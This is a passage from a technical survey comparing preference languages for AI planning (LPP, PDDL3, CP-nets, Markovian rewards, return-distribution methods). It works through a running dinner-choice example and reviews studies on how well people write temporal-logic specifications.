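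Fargier and Perny (2013), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, found the same dependence with possible states of the world in place of wishes. In one of their examples, a rule that uses only maxima and minima reverses its choice when the utilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 become 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6. The order of the outcomes is the same, but the rule also compares utilities with degrees of plausibility, and that comparison has changed. They point out that finding how the two scales correspond requires questioning the decision maker.

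Rules that use only the separate orders avoid this problem but have another, which Fargier and Perny illustrate with a cycle. Claire's dinners also produce a cycle if we add a wish to save money. Suppose crêpes are cheapest and a discount makes the restaurant cheaper than take-out.

| Wish | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food | restaurant | take-out | crêpes |
| Trouble | take-out | crêpes | restaurant |
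| Cost | crêpes | restaurant | take-out |

If the plan that does better on more wishes wins, the ranking can form a cycle, as when the restaurant beats take-out, take-out beats crêpes, and crêpes beat the restaurant. One rule in the paper prevents cycles by comparing two options only on the most plausible state where they differ. `lex` is the same rule applied to wishes in strict order of importance. A user can therefore get a consistent ranking without putting her wishes on a shared scale, but only if she is willing to let one wish overrule all the less important ones.

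### Only the worst wish counts

Under "&", only a plan's worst feature matters. Suppose Claire could also make a pizza from ingredients in the fridge. This plan has weights of 0.4 for food and 0.2 for trouble. Take-out pizza gives her the same food with less trouble, but "&" assigns 0.4 to both plans, so the planner may return either.

A wish that no plan can satisfy does more damage. If Claire adds a wish for oysters and no plan includes them, every plan has a weight of 1 under "&", so all plans tie and her other wishes no longer make any difference.

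LPP can repair this, because `lex` also accepts combined preferences, but the user has to know that she needs them. The formula `lex(P10 & P11, P10 | P11)` compares plans by the worse of each plan's two weights and breaks ties with the better one. It ranks take-out pizza above home-made pizza. This is the egalitarian rule for two wishes, and a longer list of such combinations extends it to more wishes.

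### Turning LPP into a reward

A defender of Markovian rewards can translate LPP into a reward by adding the progressed preference to the state. The state then contains everything PPLAN uses to calculate a plan's final weight.

To translate the preferences into rewards, we add a `stop` action, as Brafman and colleagues do, and allow it only when Claire has achieved her goal. Every other action earns 0, and `stop` earns minus the weight of the plan. After Claire orders and eats a pizza, the progressed preference shows that she has had pizza but no spaghetti and has ordered take-out. Under "&" this plan's weight is 0.4, so `stop` earns −0.4. The crêpes plan earns −0.5, the restaurant −0.7 and spaghetti at home −0.9. Without discounting, each plan's return is minus its weight, so rewards and LPP rank all finished plans in the same order, including ties.

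The same method works for `lex` and `leximin`, and for levels that are words. A preference has finitely many levels, so we can number all their combinations from best to worst and give `stop` a reward of minus the position. For Claire's `lex` preference, a simpler formula is 11 · food + trouble. Different food values in P10 are at least 0.1 apart, so any difference in food changes the total by at least 1.1, which is more than trouble can change it. The four plans score 0.7 for the restaurant, 0.9 for spaghetti at home, 4.4 for take-out and 5.7 for crêpes, which is the order that `lex` gives.

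So when the outcome of every plan is certain, numbers can represent any order that LPP's levels can produce. A 1954 theorem by Hausner implies that this can fail for gambles. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) uses the theorem to show that if preferences need not satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom, representing them may require a list of utilities, compared the way `lex` compares weights, that no single utility can replace.

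The translation also has to handle plans that never end, because an agent that never stops gets a total reward of 0, which is better than −0.4. We therefore have to limit the number of actions, as PPLAN does, and give the agent a reward below −1 if it reaches the limit without stopping.

Discounting can reverse the order of the finished plans. After n actions, `stop` contributes −γⁿ times the weight. The crêpes plan has three actions and a weight of 0.5, and the take-out plan has two actions and a weight of 0.4. Crêpes have the higher return if

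0.5γ³ < 0.4γ²

which is true for any γ between 0 and 0.8. With γ = 0.7, the returns are about −0.17 for crêpes and −0.20 for take-out. The agent chooses the worse dinner because the penalty arrives later.

Making all the rewards positive, so that `stop` earns 2 minus the weight, gives the agent a reason to finish, but discounting can then override Claire's ranking by favouring short plans. Suppose she cares only about food and prefers the restaurant's spaghetti to take-out pizza. The restaurant plan has four actions and a return of 2γ⁴, while take-out has a return of 1.6γ², so the agent orders pizza if γ is below about 0.89. To preserve her ranking, the designer can drop the discount or add idle steps so that every plan ends at the same time.

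In terms Abel and Ho take from linguistics, LPP and this reward differ in syntax but have the same meaning, at least for plans whose outcomes are certain. The translation starts from the user's LPP formulas and levels, so it doesn't show that she could have done without LPP.

One can also translate numbers into LPP. Bienvenu and colleagues consider a language that ranks outcomes by the total penalty for the formulas they don't satisfy. If the formulas are G₁, G₂, … and the penalties α₁, α₂, …, the LPP version is

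`sum`(G₁[0] ≫ ¬G₁[α₁], G₂[0] ≫ ¬G₂[α₂], …)

For example, a dirty kitchen at the end of the evening might carry a penalty of 0.3 and leaving home a penalty of 0.6. The translation is about as long as the original, so LPP is at least as concise as that language. But LPP can't express a penalty for every drive in a plan of unlimited length, because each formula has only one truth value per plan.

### Weighted violations in PDDL3

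PDDL3, the planning competition's language, uses explicit numeric weights. Alfonso Gerevini and Derek Long, who described it at the 2006 ICAPS workshop, considered a qualitative approach but chose weights as a simple first attempt. Each violation adds its weight to the plan's score, and the planner looks for the lowest score. If three preferences have weights of 10, 5 and 1, a plan that violates the first and third scores 11, and one that violates the second and third scores 6. In LPP this would be a `sum` of two-level chains, so PDDL3 requires the same kind of information as `sum`.

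The number of violations in PDDL3 depends on how the user states a preference. Suppose a tour operator wants every tourist to see Paris. If the operator states this as a single preference, "every tourist visits Paris", a plan that leaves out one tourist and a plan that leaves out twelve each have one violation. If the operator states a separate preference for each tourist, the first plan has one violation and the second has twelve.

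Counting makes trade-offs depend on the number of objects. Suppose a bad hotel adds 10 to the penalty and each tourist who misses Paris adds 1. If the operator can't afford both Paris and a good hotel, the best plan is the good hotel for a group of eight but Paris for a group of twelve. The operator may want this, but she has to consider group size when she chooses the weights. With LPP's "&", group size would make no difference, which could also be wrong.

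Absolute priorities are awkward to express with weights. Gerevini and Long discuss a constraint C that should always matter more than the time a plan takes. A fixed weight for C would have to exceed any possible saving of time, and there may be no known limit on how long plans can take. They suggest minimising

violations of C + (1 − 1/time)

A plan that satisfies C and takes 100 hours scores 0.99, and a plan that violates C and takes one hour scores 1. The second term stays below 1 however long the plan takes, so time only decides between plans that agree on C. If every plan takes at least an hour, the formula expresses `lex` as a single number, even with no upper limit on the times. However, a user can see the priority at once in `lex(C, time)` but has to work it out from the formula.

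### Preferences with everything else equal

LPP, PDDL3 and rewards all produce a complete ranking, but CP-nets (conditional preference networks) can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues (2011) developed them in *CP-nets* for statements such as "a round table is better than a square one". People who say this usually mean that a round table is better if the two are otherwise alike, not that any round table is better than any square one.

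In a CP-net, the user states for each feature of an outcome which other features affect her preference, and then ranks the feature's values in each case. Boutilier and colleagues give a dinner example. The diner prefers fish soup to vegetable soup. She prefers white wine with fish soup and red wine with vegetable soup. Each statement compares dinners that differ in a single feature:

1. Fish soup with white wine is better than fish soup with red, because of the wine.
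2. Fish soup with red wine is better than vegetable soup with red, because of the soup.
3. Vegetable soup with red wine is better than vegetable soup with white, because of the wine.

Together, these comparisons rank all four dinners without numbers or levels. They also make the soup more important than the wine, since the second dinner has the right soup with the wrong wine and the third has the wrong soup with the right wine. This priority follows from the user's choice of wine depending on the soup, though she never stated it.

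This example is unusual because it ranks every pair of outcomes. Suppose instead that Claire prefers spaghetti to pizza and staying in to going out, and neither preference depends on the other. Spaghetti at home is best and pizza out is worst, but the CP-net doesn't determine whether spaghetti out is better than pizza at home. If her kitchen is empty, she may have to choose between those two.

The share of outcome pairs left undecided grows quickly with the number of features. With ten independent features that have two values each, one outcome is better than another only if it is at least as good on all ten. This decides 58,025 of the 523,776 pairs, or about 11%. The best outcome is still easy to find when every combination is available, because a program can go through the features in order and pick the best value for each. In planning, some combinations are usually unavailable, because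 the actions that achieve one wish can rule out another.

Comparing two outcomes can also be difficult, because proving that one is better may require a long chain of changes to one feature at a time. *The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014) proves that deciding whether two outcomes are incomparable is PSPACE-complete, even for CP-nets without contradictions. *Complexity Results for Preference Aggregation over (m)CP-nets* (2018) covers CP-nets without circular dependencies between preferences. For these, deciding whether one outcome is better than another is still NP-hard in general, but it takes polynomial time if each feature has two values and the dependencies form a tree.

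Bienvenu and colleagues cite this kind of difficulty as an argument for complete rankings. But the difficulty comes from the chains of changes, and a ranking can leave some pairs of plans unranked without using such chains. For example, under a rule where one plan beats another only if it is at least as good on every wish and better on at least one, a program can compare two plans by reading their weights, even though many pairs remain unranked.

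### When the user hasn't decided

This simpler rule, which PP uses for "|", leaves both take-out and the restaurant as options for Claire. With a complete ranking, the choice depends on the operator. "&", `leximin` and `sum` put take-out first, while `lex` with food first picks the restaurant.

One argument for a complete ranking is that a planner has to return some plan, and Claire may be unavailable when it needs an answer. PPLAN's search also depends on completeness, because it sorts its partial plans into a single list. Without a complete order, a planner has to keep every plan that no other plan beats, and there may be a great many with several wishes.

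The objection is that a complete ranking includes decisions the user never made. Claire may have chosen "&" because it sounded like "and", without noticing that it settles the choice between a better meal and an evening at home. A ranking with gaps would show the planner which choices it needs to ask her about.

Treating undecided options as ties can also produce contradictions. We can translate an abstract example from Boutilier and colleagues into meals. Suppose Claire hasn't decided between pizza and noodles, and we record that she is indifferent between them when everything else is equal. She prefers beer to tea with pizza, and tea to beer with noodles. Then pizza with beer is better than pizza with tea, which is as good as noodles with tea. Noodles with tea is better than noodles with beer, which is as good as pizza with beer, so pizza with beer would have to be better than itself.

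A single reward doesn't help here any more than LPP does, because it also ranks every pair. Several rankings together can represent the gap. Boutilier and colleagues count one outcome as better than another only if it is better in every complete ranking that fits the user's statements. One could do the same with a list of rewards of the kind Vamplew and colleagues recommend. The planner could then narrow the choice to take-out and the restaurant, ask Claire about those two, and apply a default operator only if she doesn't reply. This keeps most of the practical benefit of a complete ranking but requires a more complicated search.

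Two experiments would help show how much structure people's preferences have. In the first, people would grade the alternatives for each wish separately, then again a week later. If their orders stayed the same but their grades shifted relative to those for other wishes, "&" would give unstable results, and `lex` or a ranking with gaps would be safer. If even the gaps between grades were stable, there would be little reason to avoid `sum`.

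The second would distinguish indecision from indifference. Researchers could find two plans that a person can't choose between, then improve one slightly, for instance by lowering its price. Someone who was indifferent should now choose the better one. If many people still couldn't choose, a language that forces every pair into an order or a tie would misrepresent what they want.

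## What happens to ranked preferences when outcomes are uncertain

In LPP, the effect of every action is known in advance, so the planner only has to compare finished plans. In many real problems, a delivery may not arrive or a restaurant may be closed. The agent then chooses a policy that may lead to any of several histories, so someone has to turn the user's ranking of histories into a ranking of gambles on those histories.

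### A certain pizza or a coin flip

Suppose a new Italian place delivers spaghetti on half of evenings. Claire can order a pizza now, or wait to find out whether the Italian place is delivering. By the time she knows, the pizza place will have closed, so if there is no delivery, she has to drive to the restaurant. Under her food and time preferences, combined with "&", spaghetti at home has a weight of 0, take-out pizza 0.4 and the restaurant 0.7.

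The obvious method is to average the weights. Waiting gives 0.5 · 0 + 0.5 · 0.7 = 0.35, which is better than the 0.4 Claire would get for certain by ordering the pizza, so she waits. If she had written 0.9 for the restaurant instead of 0.7, the three evenings would still be in the same order, but waiting would average 0.45, and she would order the pizza.

A ranking of outcomes therefore doesn't determine which gamble is better. If Claire writes 0.7, she means that she would wait if the chance of a delivery were 45% but not if it were 40%. If she writes 0.9, she means that she would wait only if the chance exceeded about 56%. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction obtains this kind of information from choices between gambles, but LPP doesn't require users to supply it.

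With several wishes, the result also depends on whether we first combine the wishes or average over outcomes. Suppose a policy leads, with equal chances, to an evening with perfect food and the worst possible trouble, or to one with the worst food and no trouble. "&" gives each evening a weight of 1, so the average is 1. If we average first, food and trouble each get 0.5, and "&" gives 0.5. Combining first suits a user who wants every evening to be balanced, while averaging first is enough for one who only wants good and bad features to balance out over many evenings.

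### Numbers derived from an order

A program can supply the numbers itself. In *Probabilistic Planning with Prioritized Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives*, a user lists temporal goals in order, such as "reach b, or failing that a or c". With n goals in the list, a history that achieves the k-th goal scores k/(n + 1), and a history that achieves none scores 1. The planner looks for the policy with the lowest average score.

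To do so, it builds what amounts to a reward machine, which tracks all the goals. When the agent ends the task, the machine gives a reward of n + 1 − k if the agent has achieved the k-th of n alternatives, or 0 if it has achieved none. In a test on a grid where the robot sometimes slipped sideways, the policy reached b more often from most starting cells than a policy that treated all three places equally.

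The user only ranks the alternatives, but the formula spaces their scores evenly, so adding an alternative can change a decision even if none of the available choices can lead to it. Claire's three evenings score 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, where lower is better, so waiting averages 0.5 and ties with pizza. If she adds home-made crêpes, which neither choice can lead to, between pizza and the restaurant, pizza scores 0.4 and waiting still averages 0.5, so she orders the pizza. If she puts crêpes between spaghetti and pizza instead, pizza scores 0.6 and she waits.

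### Ranked wishes first, expected reward second

Another approach applies the ranking before it uses any numbers. Fritz and McIlraith, in *Decision-Theoretic GOLOG with Qualitative Preferences*, start from a version of Golog in which actions can have chance outcomes and situations earn rewards. Their example is Fiona, who has to travel from Toronto to Edinburgh for work. A Golog program specifies that she must book a flight and a hotel for certain dates. She would rather not change planes at Heathrow, and she wants a hotel near the castle, or near the airport if she lands late at night. She also wants to save money, but would pay $100 more for a direct flight and up to $200 more for extra days of sightseeing.

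The wishes about Heathrow and the hotel are temporal formulas in order of importance, while the dollar amounts are costs and rewards. The planner handles them as follows:

1. It turns each formula into a small Golog program by progression. The runs of this program are exactly the histories, up to a chosen length, that satisfy the formula.
2. It runs these programs in step with the travel program, so that only actions permitted by all of them remain.
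3. It looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that can satisfy both wishes. If there are none, it tries the more important wish alone, then the less important one, and finally the travel program without either.

A smaller example shows the third step. A traveller can drive or fly. Her most important wish is not to end up poor, and she would also rather not drive. Flying would leave her poor, so no plan satisfies both wishes. The planner gives up her wish not to drive, which is less important, and she drives.

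Fritz and McIlraith prove that every successful run of the resulting policy satisfies the ranked wishes as well as possible, and that the policy has the highest expected reward among policies with this property. For Fiona's trip, their program considered 36,450 combinations of dates, flights, hotels and rooms.

But the guarantee covers only successful runs, and the planner moves down the list only when the chance of success is zero. If Claire ranks spaghetti at home first, the plan will be to wait even if the Italian place delivers on only one evening in a hundred. Fritz and McIlraith mention in a footnote that the planner could require a minimum probability instead. With a minimum of 30%, Claire would wait if the chance of delivery were 31% but order pizza if it were 29%. Someone would also have to choose the minimum, which is again a number about risk.

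### Accepting only safe improvements

*Opportunistic Qualitative Planning in Stochastic Systems with Preferences over Temporal Logic Objectives* handles rankings with gaps more cautiously. Like Brafman and colleagues' method for rewards, its planner tracks each temporal goal with a finite automaton and adds the automata's states to those of the MDP. It then groups the extended states by the best goals achieved and draws an arrow from one group to another if the user prefers the second. It leaves two groups unconnected if the user hasn't ranked them.

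For each extended state, the planner finds the best groups the agent can be certain of reaching. A move is an *improvement* if one of the best groups the agent can guarantee afterwards is better than one of the best it could guarantee before. A strategy is *safe* if it never risks a move after which one of the best guaranteed groups is worse than one of the best before. Some safe strategies guarantee an improvement, while others only make one possible.

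In the paper's example, a cleaning robot prefers both B and E to A, with no preference recorded between B and E. From one cell, with four units of battery left, it cannot guarantee reaching B in particular or E in particular, but if it goes west, it is certain to reach one of the two. With two units left, it no longer has this guarantee, but going west may still take it to a cell from which B or E is certain.

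Under this rule, Claire should order the pizza even if the Italian place delivers on 99 evenings out of 100, because by waiting she gives up a guaranteed pizza and may end up at the restaurant. If the pizza place stayed open late, waiting would be safe, and under the same rule she should wait however unlikely a delivery was. Two methods that rely on the ranking therefore give opposite answers to her original question at almost any odds.

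### Comparing policies by their probabilities

Both methods ignore most of the information in the probabilities. Rahmani, Kulkarni and Fu (2024), in *Preference-Based Planning in Stochastic Environments*, use all of it while still allowing some outcomes to be unranked against each other. In their example, a robot bee pollinates Bob's garden on a battery that lasts 12 steps. It has to hide when a bird comes near, and it can't pollinate in the rain. Bob most wants it to pollinate tulips and then another kind of flower. The worst outcome is that it pollinates no tulips and at most one other kind. Two outcomes fall in between, and Bob hasn't ranked them against each other: pollinating only tulips, and pollinating daisies or orchids first and then another kind.

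One policy beats another if it is at least as likely to end in each of several sets of good outcomes, and more likely to end in at least one of them. The result depends on which sets we compare. The table uses the probabilities from an abstract example in the paper.

| Outcome | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Tulips, then another kind | 30% | 0% |
| Two kinds, not starting with tulips | 20% | 50% |
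| Tulips only | 0% | 30% |
| Worst outcome | 50% | 20% |

The choice between the *weak*, *weak\**, and *strong* orders expresses an attitude to risk. The *weak* order compares policies, for each outcome, by their probability of doing at least that well. Policy A has a better chance of the best outcome, 30% against 0%. It ties with B on "the best outcome or two kinds" (50%) and on "the best outcome or tulips only" (30%), so A ranks higher. The *weak\** order compares policies by their probability of avoiding each outcome and everything below it. It replaces the comparison on the best outcome with one on avoiding the worst, where B has 80% and A has 50%, so B ranks higher. The *strong* order uses all these comparisons and leaves the two policies unranked.

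If the user has ranked every outcome, the three orders agree, but they may still leave some policies unranked. For example, they rank neither a guaranteed pizza nor waiting above the other for Claire. The guaranteed pizza gives her no chance of spaghetti at home and a 100% chance of pizza or better, while both chances are 50% if she waits.

To find the unbeaten policies, Rahmani and colleagues treat maximising the probability of ending in each set of outcomes as a separate objective. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does better on one objective without doing worse on another, and they prove that every such policy is unbeaten in the chosen order. To pick a single policy, they weight the objectives. Claire's weights correspond to the gaps between her levels. With the original levels, the chance of spaghetti at home gets a weight of 0.4 and the chance of pizza or better gets 0.3.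 Waiting scores 0.2 + 0.15 = 0.35 and pizza scores 0.3, so she waits, as she did when we averaged the levels.

### What a single reward cannot express

An agent with numeric rewards handles uncertain outcomes by maximising its expected return. This rule excludes many other attitudes to risk and ways of combining objectives. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, study which of these a single Markovian reward can reproduce when the states, transitions and discount are fixed. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, because a learning agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy and must choose well among those it does find. If only the best policy mattered, a designer could make any fixed choice of actions optimal with some reward, but would already have to know which actions to choose.

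Their first theorem is that if a single reward can correctly rank the policies for a task with several rewards, then so can a weighted sum of those rewards. Except in trivial cases, no single reward can therefore rank policies by their lowest average reward, by how many rewards reach a target, or by one reward subject to a minimum for another.

Suppose Claire can have a dinner that scores 1 for taste and 0 for tidiness, or one that scores 0 for taste and 1 for tidiness. If she judges a policy by the lower of its two average scores, both dinners score 0, but a coin flip between them averages 0.5 for both taste and tidiness, so it scores 0.5. A single reward would have to give the two dinners the same value, because she ranks them equally. The coin flip would then have the same expected reward as either dinner, so the reward couldn't represent her preference for it.

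Caution about risk causes a similar problem. Many people prefer a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists often represent this with a curve that flattens out, such as the square root. The certain 5 is then worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. If a designer wants Claire's total reward over two evenings to be the square root of the number of good dinners, a good second dinner should add 1 if the first was bad, but only 0.41 if the first was good. A reward that doesn't depend on the first evening can't do both.

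Skalse and Abate prove a general version for discount factors of at least 0.5. If two Markovian rewards put all infinite histories in the same order, their returns differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. A designer therefore cannot change the rewards for individual steps so that the new return is the square root of the old one, or any other nonlinear increasing function of it. For these rewards, a ranking of all infinite histories also determines every choice between gambles, which a ranking of three dinners does not.

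Tree-shaped environments are an exception. Only one history leads to each state, so the state reveals the whole past, and the designer can assign any value to each complete history. But she needs to know the environment in detail, and her reward may lead to different behaviour in other environments.

Skalse and Abate also discuss *modal* tasks, which concern what an agent could do as well as what it does. For example, Claire may want to be able to get home at any time, even on evenings when she decides to stay out. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can penalise the states from which she can't get home. But no single reward works in all environments, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. Skalse and Abate suggest that modal tasks could make agents safer when a simulation is inaccurate, because an agent that avoids states close to danger has a margin for error.

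LPP's temporal formulas can't express modal tasks either, because each formula describes a single history. The situation calculus can express them when actions have known effects. For example, "Claire can still get home from s" means that at(home, s′) holds for some executable situation s′ with s ⊑ s′, whether or not s′ is part of her plan.

### Strict priority under risk

Skalse and Abate rule out strict priority, among other rules, unless the rewards are trivial, equivalent or exact opposites. When outcomes are known, a single number can reproduce `lex`, as 11 · food + trouble did for Claire's dinners. This does not carry over to gambles, because strict priority violates von Neumann and Morgenstern's continuity axiom.

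Suppose Claire wants above all to minimize her chance of driving in the snow, and considers food only when that chance is equal. Let A be spaghetti at home, B pizza at home, and C a drive through the snow to eat spaghetti. She prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires some gamble between A and C to be exactly as good as B. But any gamble that includes C, even with a chance of one in a million, has a higher risk of driving in the snow than B does, so it is worse than B. Without C, the gamble is just A, which is better than B. No gamble between A and C is therefore exactly as good as B, so expected utility, which changes gradually with the odds, can't represent her preferences.

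A large penalty only approximates this, because no finite penalty reduces the acceptable risk to zero. If spaghetti is worth 1 more than pizza and driving in the snow carries a penalty of 100, Claire accepts a gamble on A and C when the chance of C is below 1%. With a penalty of 10,000, she accepts risks below 0.01%.

This may not count against rewards. When outcomes are uncertain, two policies rarely carry exactly the same risk. If one has a 0.10% chance of a drive in the snow and another 0.11%, strict priority selects the first, even if the second offers much better food. Most users would probably treat such risks as equal. Claire could instead accept any risk below 1% and choose by food within that limit. But a single reward can't express this rule either, and a fixed limit on risk violates the independence axiom.

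### Adding a running total to the state

If the designer may change the state, she can recover many of the attitudes to risk that Skalse and Abate rule out. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a running total of past rewards, which they call the *stock*. If the stock is c and the agent earns r, the new stock is

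c′ = (c + r) / γ

Dividing by γ keeps the stock comparable with future rewards. With γ = 0.5, a stock of −8 and a reward of 2 add up to −6, and dividing by γ gives a new stock of −12. A reward of 12 at the next step would bring the total to zero, because it is worth 6 now.

The designer chooses the starting stock and a function f, and the agent maximises the expected value of f(x), where x is the starting stock plus the return.

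| Goal | f(x) |
|---|---|
| Highest average return | x |
| Return as close as possible to a target | −\|x\| |
| Best chance of exceeding a threshold | 1 if x > 0, otherwise 0 |
| Best average over the worst cases | x if x < 0, otherwise 0 |

For the second and third goals, the starting stock is minus the target or threshold. For the last goal, a program searches for a suitable starting stock. In an example from the paper, an agent earns 1 for each apple it collects and maximises −|x| without discounting. It collects three apples if its starting stock is −3 and two if it is −2, so a single trained agent can carry out different instructions. The group also trained an agent to play the video game Pong, and it could aim for different final scores depending on its starting stock.

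The stock matters because the best action can depend on past luck. Suppose Claire scores her dinners and wants a total above 9 over two evenings. On the second evening she can have a certain 5, or an even chance of 10 or 0. If the first dinner scored 5, the stock has risen from −9 to −4, and the certain 5 is enough. If it scored 0, the stock is still −9 and only the gamble can succeed. Including the stock in the state also lets ordinary rewards express the square-root example, with a good dinner earning 1 if the stock is 0 and 0.41 if it is 1.

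Without the stock, dynamic programming can handle only straight lines and exponential curves, at least in undiscounted problems of limited length. Exponentials work because past rewards multiply the value of every remaining option by the same factor, which doesn't change which option is best. This is compatible with Skalse and Abate's theorem, because dynamic programming evaluates the exponential directly and doesn't need step rewards that add up to it.

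The stock method works for any function f in undiscounted problems of limited length. For endless problems with discounting, Ávila Pires and colleagues can guarantee good results only under further conditions, and they show how the method can fail with the threshold goal. Suppose an agent can collect 1 and stop, or wait without penalty, and its goal is to end with any total above zero. Waiting one more step never reduces its chance of success, so the method may recommend waiting at every step, and the agent then never collects anything.

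The method also requires that if one option is at least as good as another from every starting point, it is also at least as good when the starting point is random. Claire's rule of accepting at most a 50% chance of a dirty kitchen violates this condition. Since the stock records only totals, preferences about the order of events still need an automaton.

### Testing attitudes to risk

Researchers could test whether levels are enough by asking people to grade several plans, then offering them choices between getting one plan for sure and a gamble on others. If averaging the grades predicted their choices, the grades would work as utilities, and there would be little reason to avoid numeric rewards. If people who gave the same grades made different choices, a planner would need separate information about their attitude to risk, or would have to show them every unbeaten policy.

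To test for strict priority, researchers could offer people something they want in return for a small risk to their most important wish, and repeat the offer as the risk falls from one in a hundred to one in a million. If most people accepted at some point, a large penalty for failing the most important wish would represent their preferences well enough. Those who refused every time would need a method that keeps the two wishes separate.

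Researchers could also count the unbeaten policies in realistic travel and household problems. If a ranking usually left only two or three, the user could choose among them. If it left hundreds, she would need numbers, or a fixed rule about risk, to narrow them down.

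## How the preferences are obtained from people

So far, Claire's preferences have come as finished formulas with levels attached, but a real user has to produce them. Bienvenu and colleagues say they use levels mainly because levels are "much easier to elicit" than numeric utilities.

### Levels or numbers

Their argument is plausible, because Claire has to be more exact when a planner adds her levels than when it only compares them. Under `sum`, for example, the crêpes plan and the restaurant tie, so even a small change in one of her levels could decide between them.

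But Bienvenu and colleagues give no data to support the claim. They write that people who used or reviewed their work liked `lex`, `leximin` and `sum`, but admit that no usability study has confirmed the operators are useful.

Bienvenu and colleagues mention that Sohrabi and others used LPP to customise combinations of web services, and that Liaskos and others used it to specify goals for new software. Visser, Thangarajah and Harland (2011), in *Reasoning About Preferences in BDI Agent Systems*, adapted it for agents that choose among ready-made plans. In their system, a programmer labels each plan with properties such as the payment method or the quality of the hotel. A traveller can then give planes a level of 0 and trains a level of 100 without knowing how the agent organises its plans. Visser and colleagues implemented this in about 3,000 lines of code and tried it on examples, but they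 report no test with travellers. These applications are evidence that LPP can express useful preferences and that programs can act on them, but they do not show whether ordinary users can state their preferences in it.

The claim that people find numbers difficult needs evidence too. Alinejad, Velasquez and colleagues (2025), in *RLAF*, argue that even with a formal specification, designers often have to adjust the numbers to prevent unintended behaviour. For their experiments, they wrote a reward by hand, with +3 for each subgoal in the right order, −1 for one out of order, +9 for finishing correctly, −3 for finishing with subgoals missing and −0.1 per step. Agents often learned less efficiently from this reward than from rewards fitted to comparisons. But this is one set of numbers, chosen by experts, and the experiment measured how fast agents learned, not how well people can put their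 wishes into numbers.

### Mistakes in temporal logic

Somebody has to write the formulas, whether the user attaches levels or rewards to them. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how well people do this. They began the project after a talk on robot planning in which the speaker made a mistake while introducing temporal logic and nobody else in the audience seemed to notice.

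The researchers tested 90 students in a preliminary round, then three more groups. Participants translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. The table shows the share of wrong answers.

| Participants | Formula to English | English to formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students, 2021 | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers, 2021 | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, 2022 | 24% | 47% |

All of them had some training. The students in 2021 had attended four lectures and completed a lab session and two assignments on the subject. Like LPP's users, they wrote operators as English words, including `always`, `eventually` and `until`, so familiar names alone don't prevent mistakes.

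The most common mistake in writing was to leave out an `always`. Suppose Claire wants to wash up whenever she has cooked:

`always(¬∃x occ(cook(x)) ∨ eventually(occ(cleanDishes)))`

Without the `always`, the formula applies only to her first action. If she starts the evening by driving to the store, the formula is true no matter what she cooks later or how she leaves the kitchen. When reading formulas, about half the students in 2021 and nine of the eleven in 2022 forgot at least once that `until(φ, ψ)` requires ψ to happen.

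Greenman and colleagues also showed participants a formula and a history and asked whether the history satisfied the formula. This task was easier. In 2021 they found evidence of a misconception in 64 of the students' 513 answers, or about 12%.

Checking a specification is harder than checking one history, because the user has to consider every plan it allows. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) had 62 people check specifications, most of whom had little or no experience with formal ones. Each person saw 30 problems from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each problem had a starting position and some rules for a team of robots, written in signal temporal logic, which adds time limits to the usual operators. Participants had to decide whether every plan that followed the rules would win, whether some would lose, or whether no plan could follow the rules.

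Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Since the rules were valid in half of the problems, someone who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50%. Participants leaned towards that answer and often failed to notice when a rule allowed a losing plan. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Claire's original time preference had the same kind of flaw as those rules, since it fitted the dinner with the uneaten pizza as well as ordinary take-out.

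Translating the symbols into English or drawing the rules as a decision tree did not significantly change accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. People with experience of formal methods were somewhat more accurate, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Siu and colleagues found the same difficulty in the data from *Little Tricky Logic*, where participants were less accurate at judging histories that violated the formula. They also reviewed 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable, and found that none had tested this on people other than its authors.

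More training might help. *Tempus fugit* (2026) presents a computer game that teaches the basics of reading temporal logic, though its designers don't expect it to replace a course.

These results weaken the case for asking users to write LPP by hand, but they don't favour numeric rewards, because a user who attaches rewards to histories has to write the same formulas. LPP also has variables, which give users more chances to make mistakes.

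### One sentence with two readings

Some errors come from ambiguity in the English. In 2021, Greenman and colleagues classified 18 of the students' formulas as correct for a reasonable but unintended reading of the sentence.

Suppose Claire says, "I'd rather cook, unless the kitchen is dirty." With *cooks* again standing for the formula that she cooks something during the evening, one LPP reading is

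`kitchenClean` : *cooks*

Here `kitchenClean` refers to the start of the evening, so if the kitchen is dirty then, every plan has a weight of 0 and this preference makes no difference to the choice. Another reading is that on such evenings she would rather not cook:

(`kitchenClean` : *cooks*) & (`¬kitchenClean` : ¬*cooks*)

If the kitchen is clean at the start of the evening, the two readings give every plan the same weight. Suppose instead that it is dirty and Claire has the ingredients for crêpes.

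| Plan | Makes no difference | Would rather not cook |
|---|---|---|
| clean the dishes, cook crêpes, eat them | 0 | 1 |
| order pizza, eat it | 0 | 0 |

The two readings differ on washing up first and then cooking. Claire might not notice the difference for a long time, because a planner that prefers shorter plans when weights are equal would order pizza under both. Suppose she adds that she likes crêpes best (0) and pizza less (0.4), and combines this with her original wish using "&". Under the first reading, the crêpes plan has a weight of 0 and pizza has 0.4, so the planner has her wash up and cook. Under the second, the crêpes plan has a weight of 1, so the planner orders pizza.

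She could also mean that she is happy to cook once the kitchen is clean. She would then prefer washing up and cooking to take-out even if she didn't want crêpes.

### Asking about plans

Claire can settle this without reading a formula if somebody asks her about the plan on which the readings disagree. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, have a program choose such questions. It works as follows:

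1. The user labels a few histories as acceptable or unacceptable.
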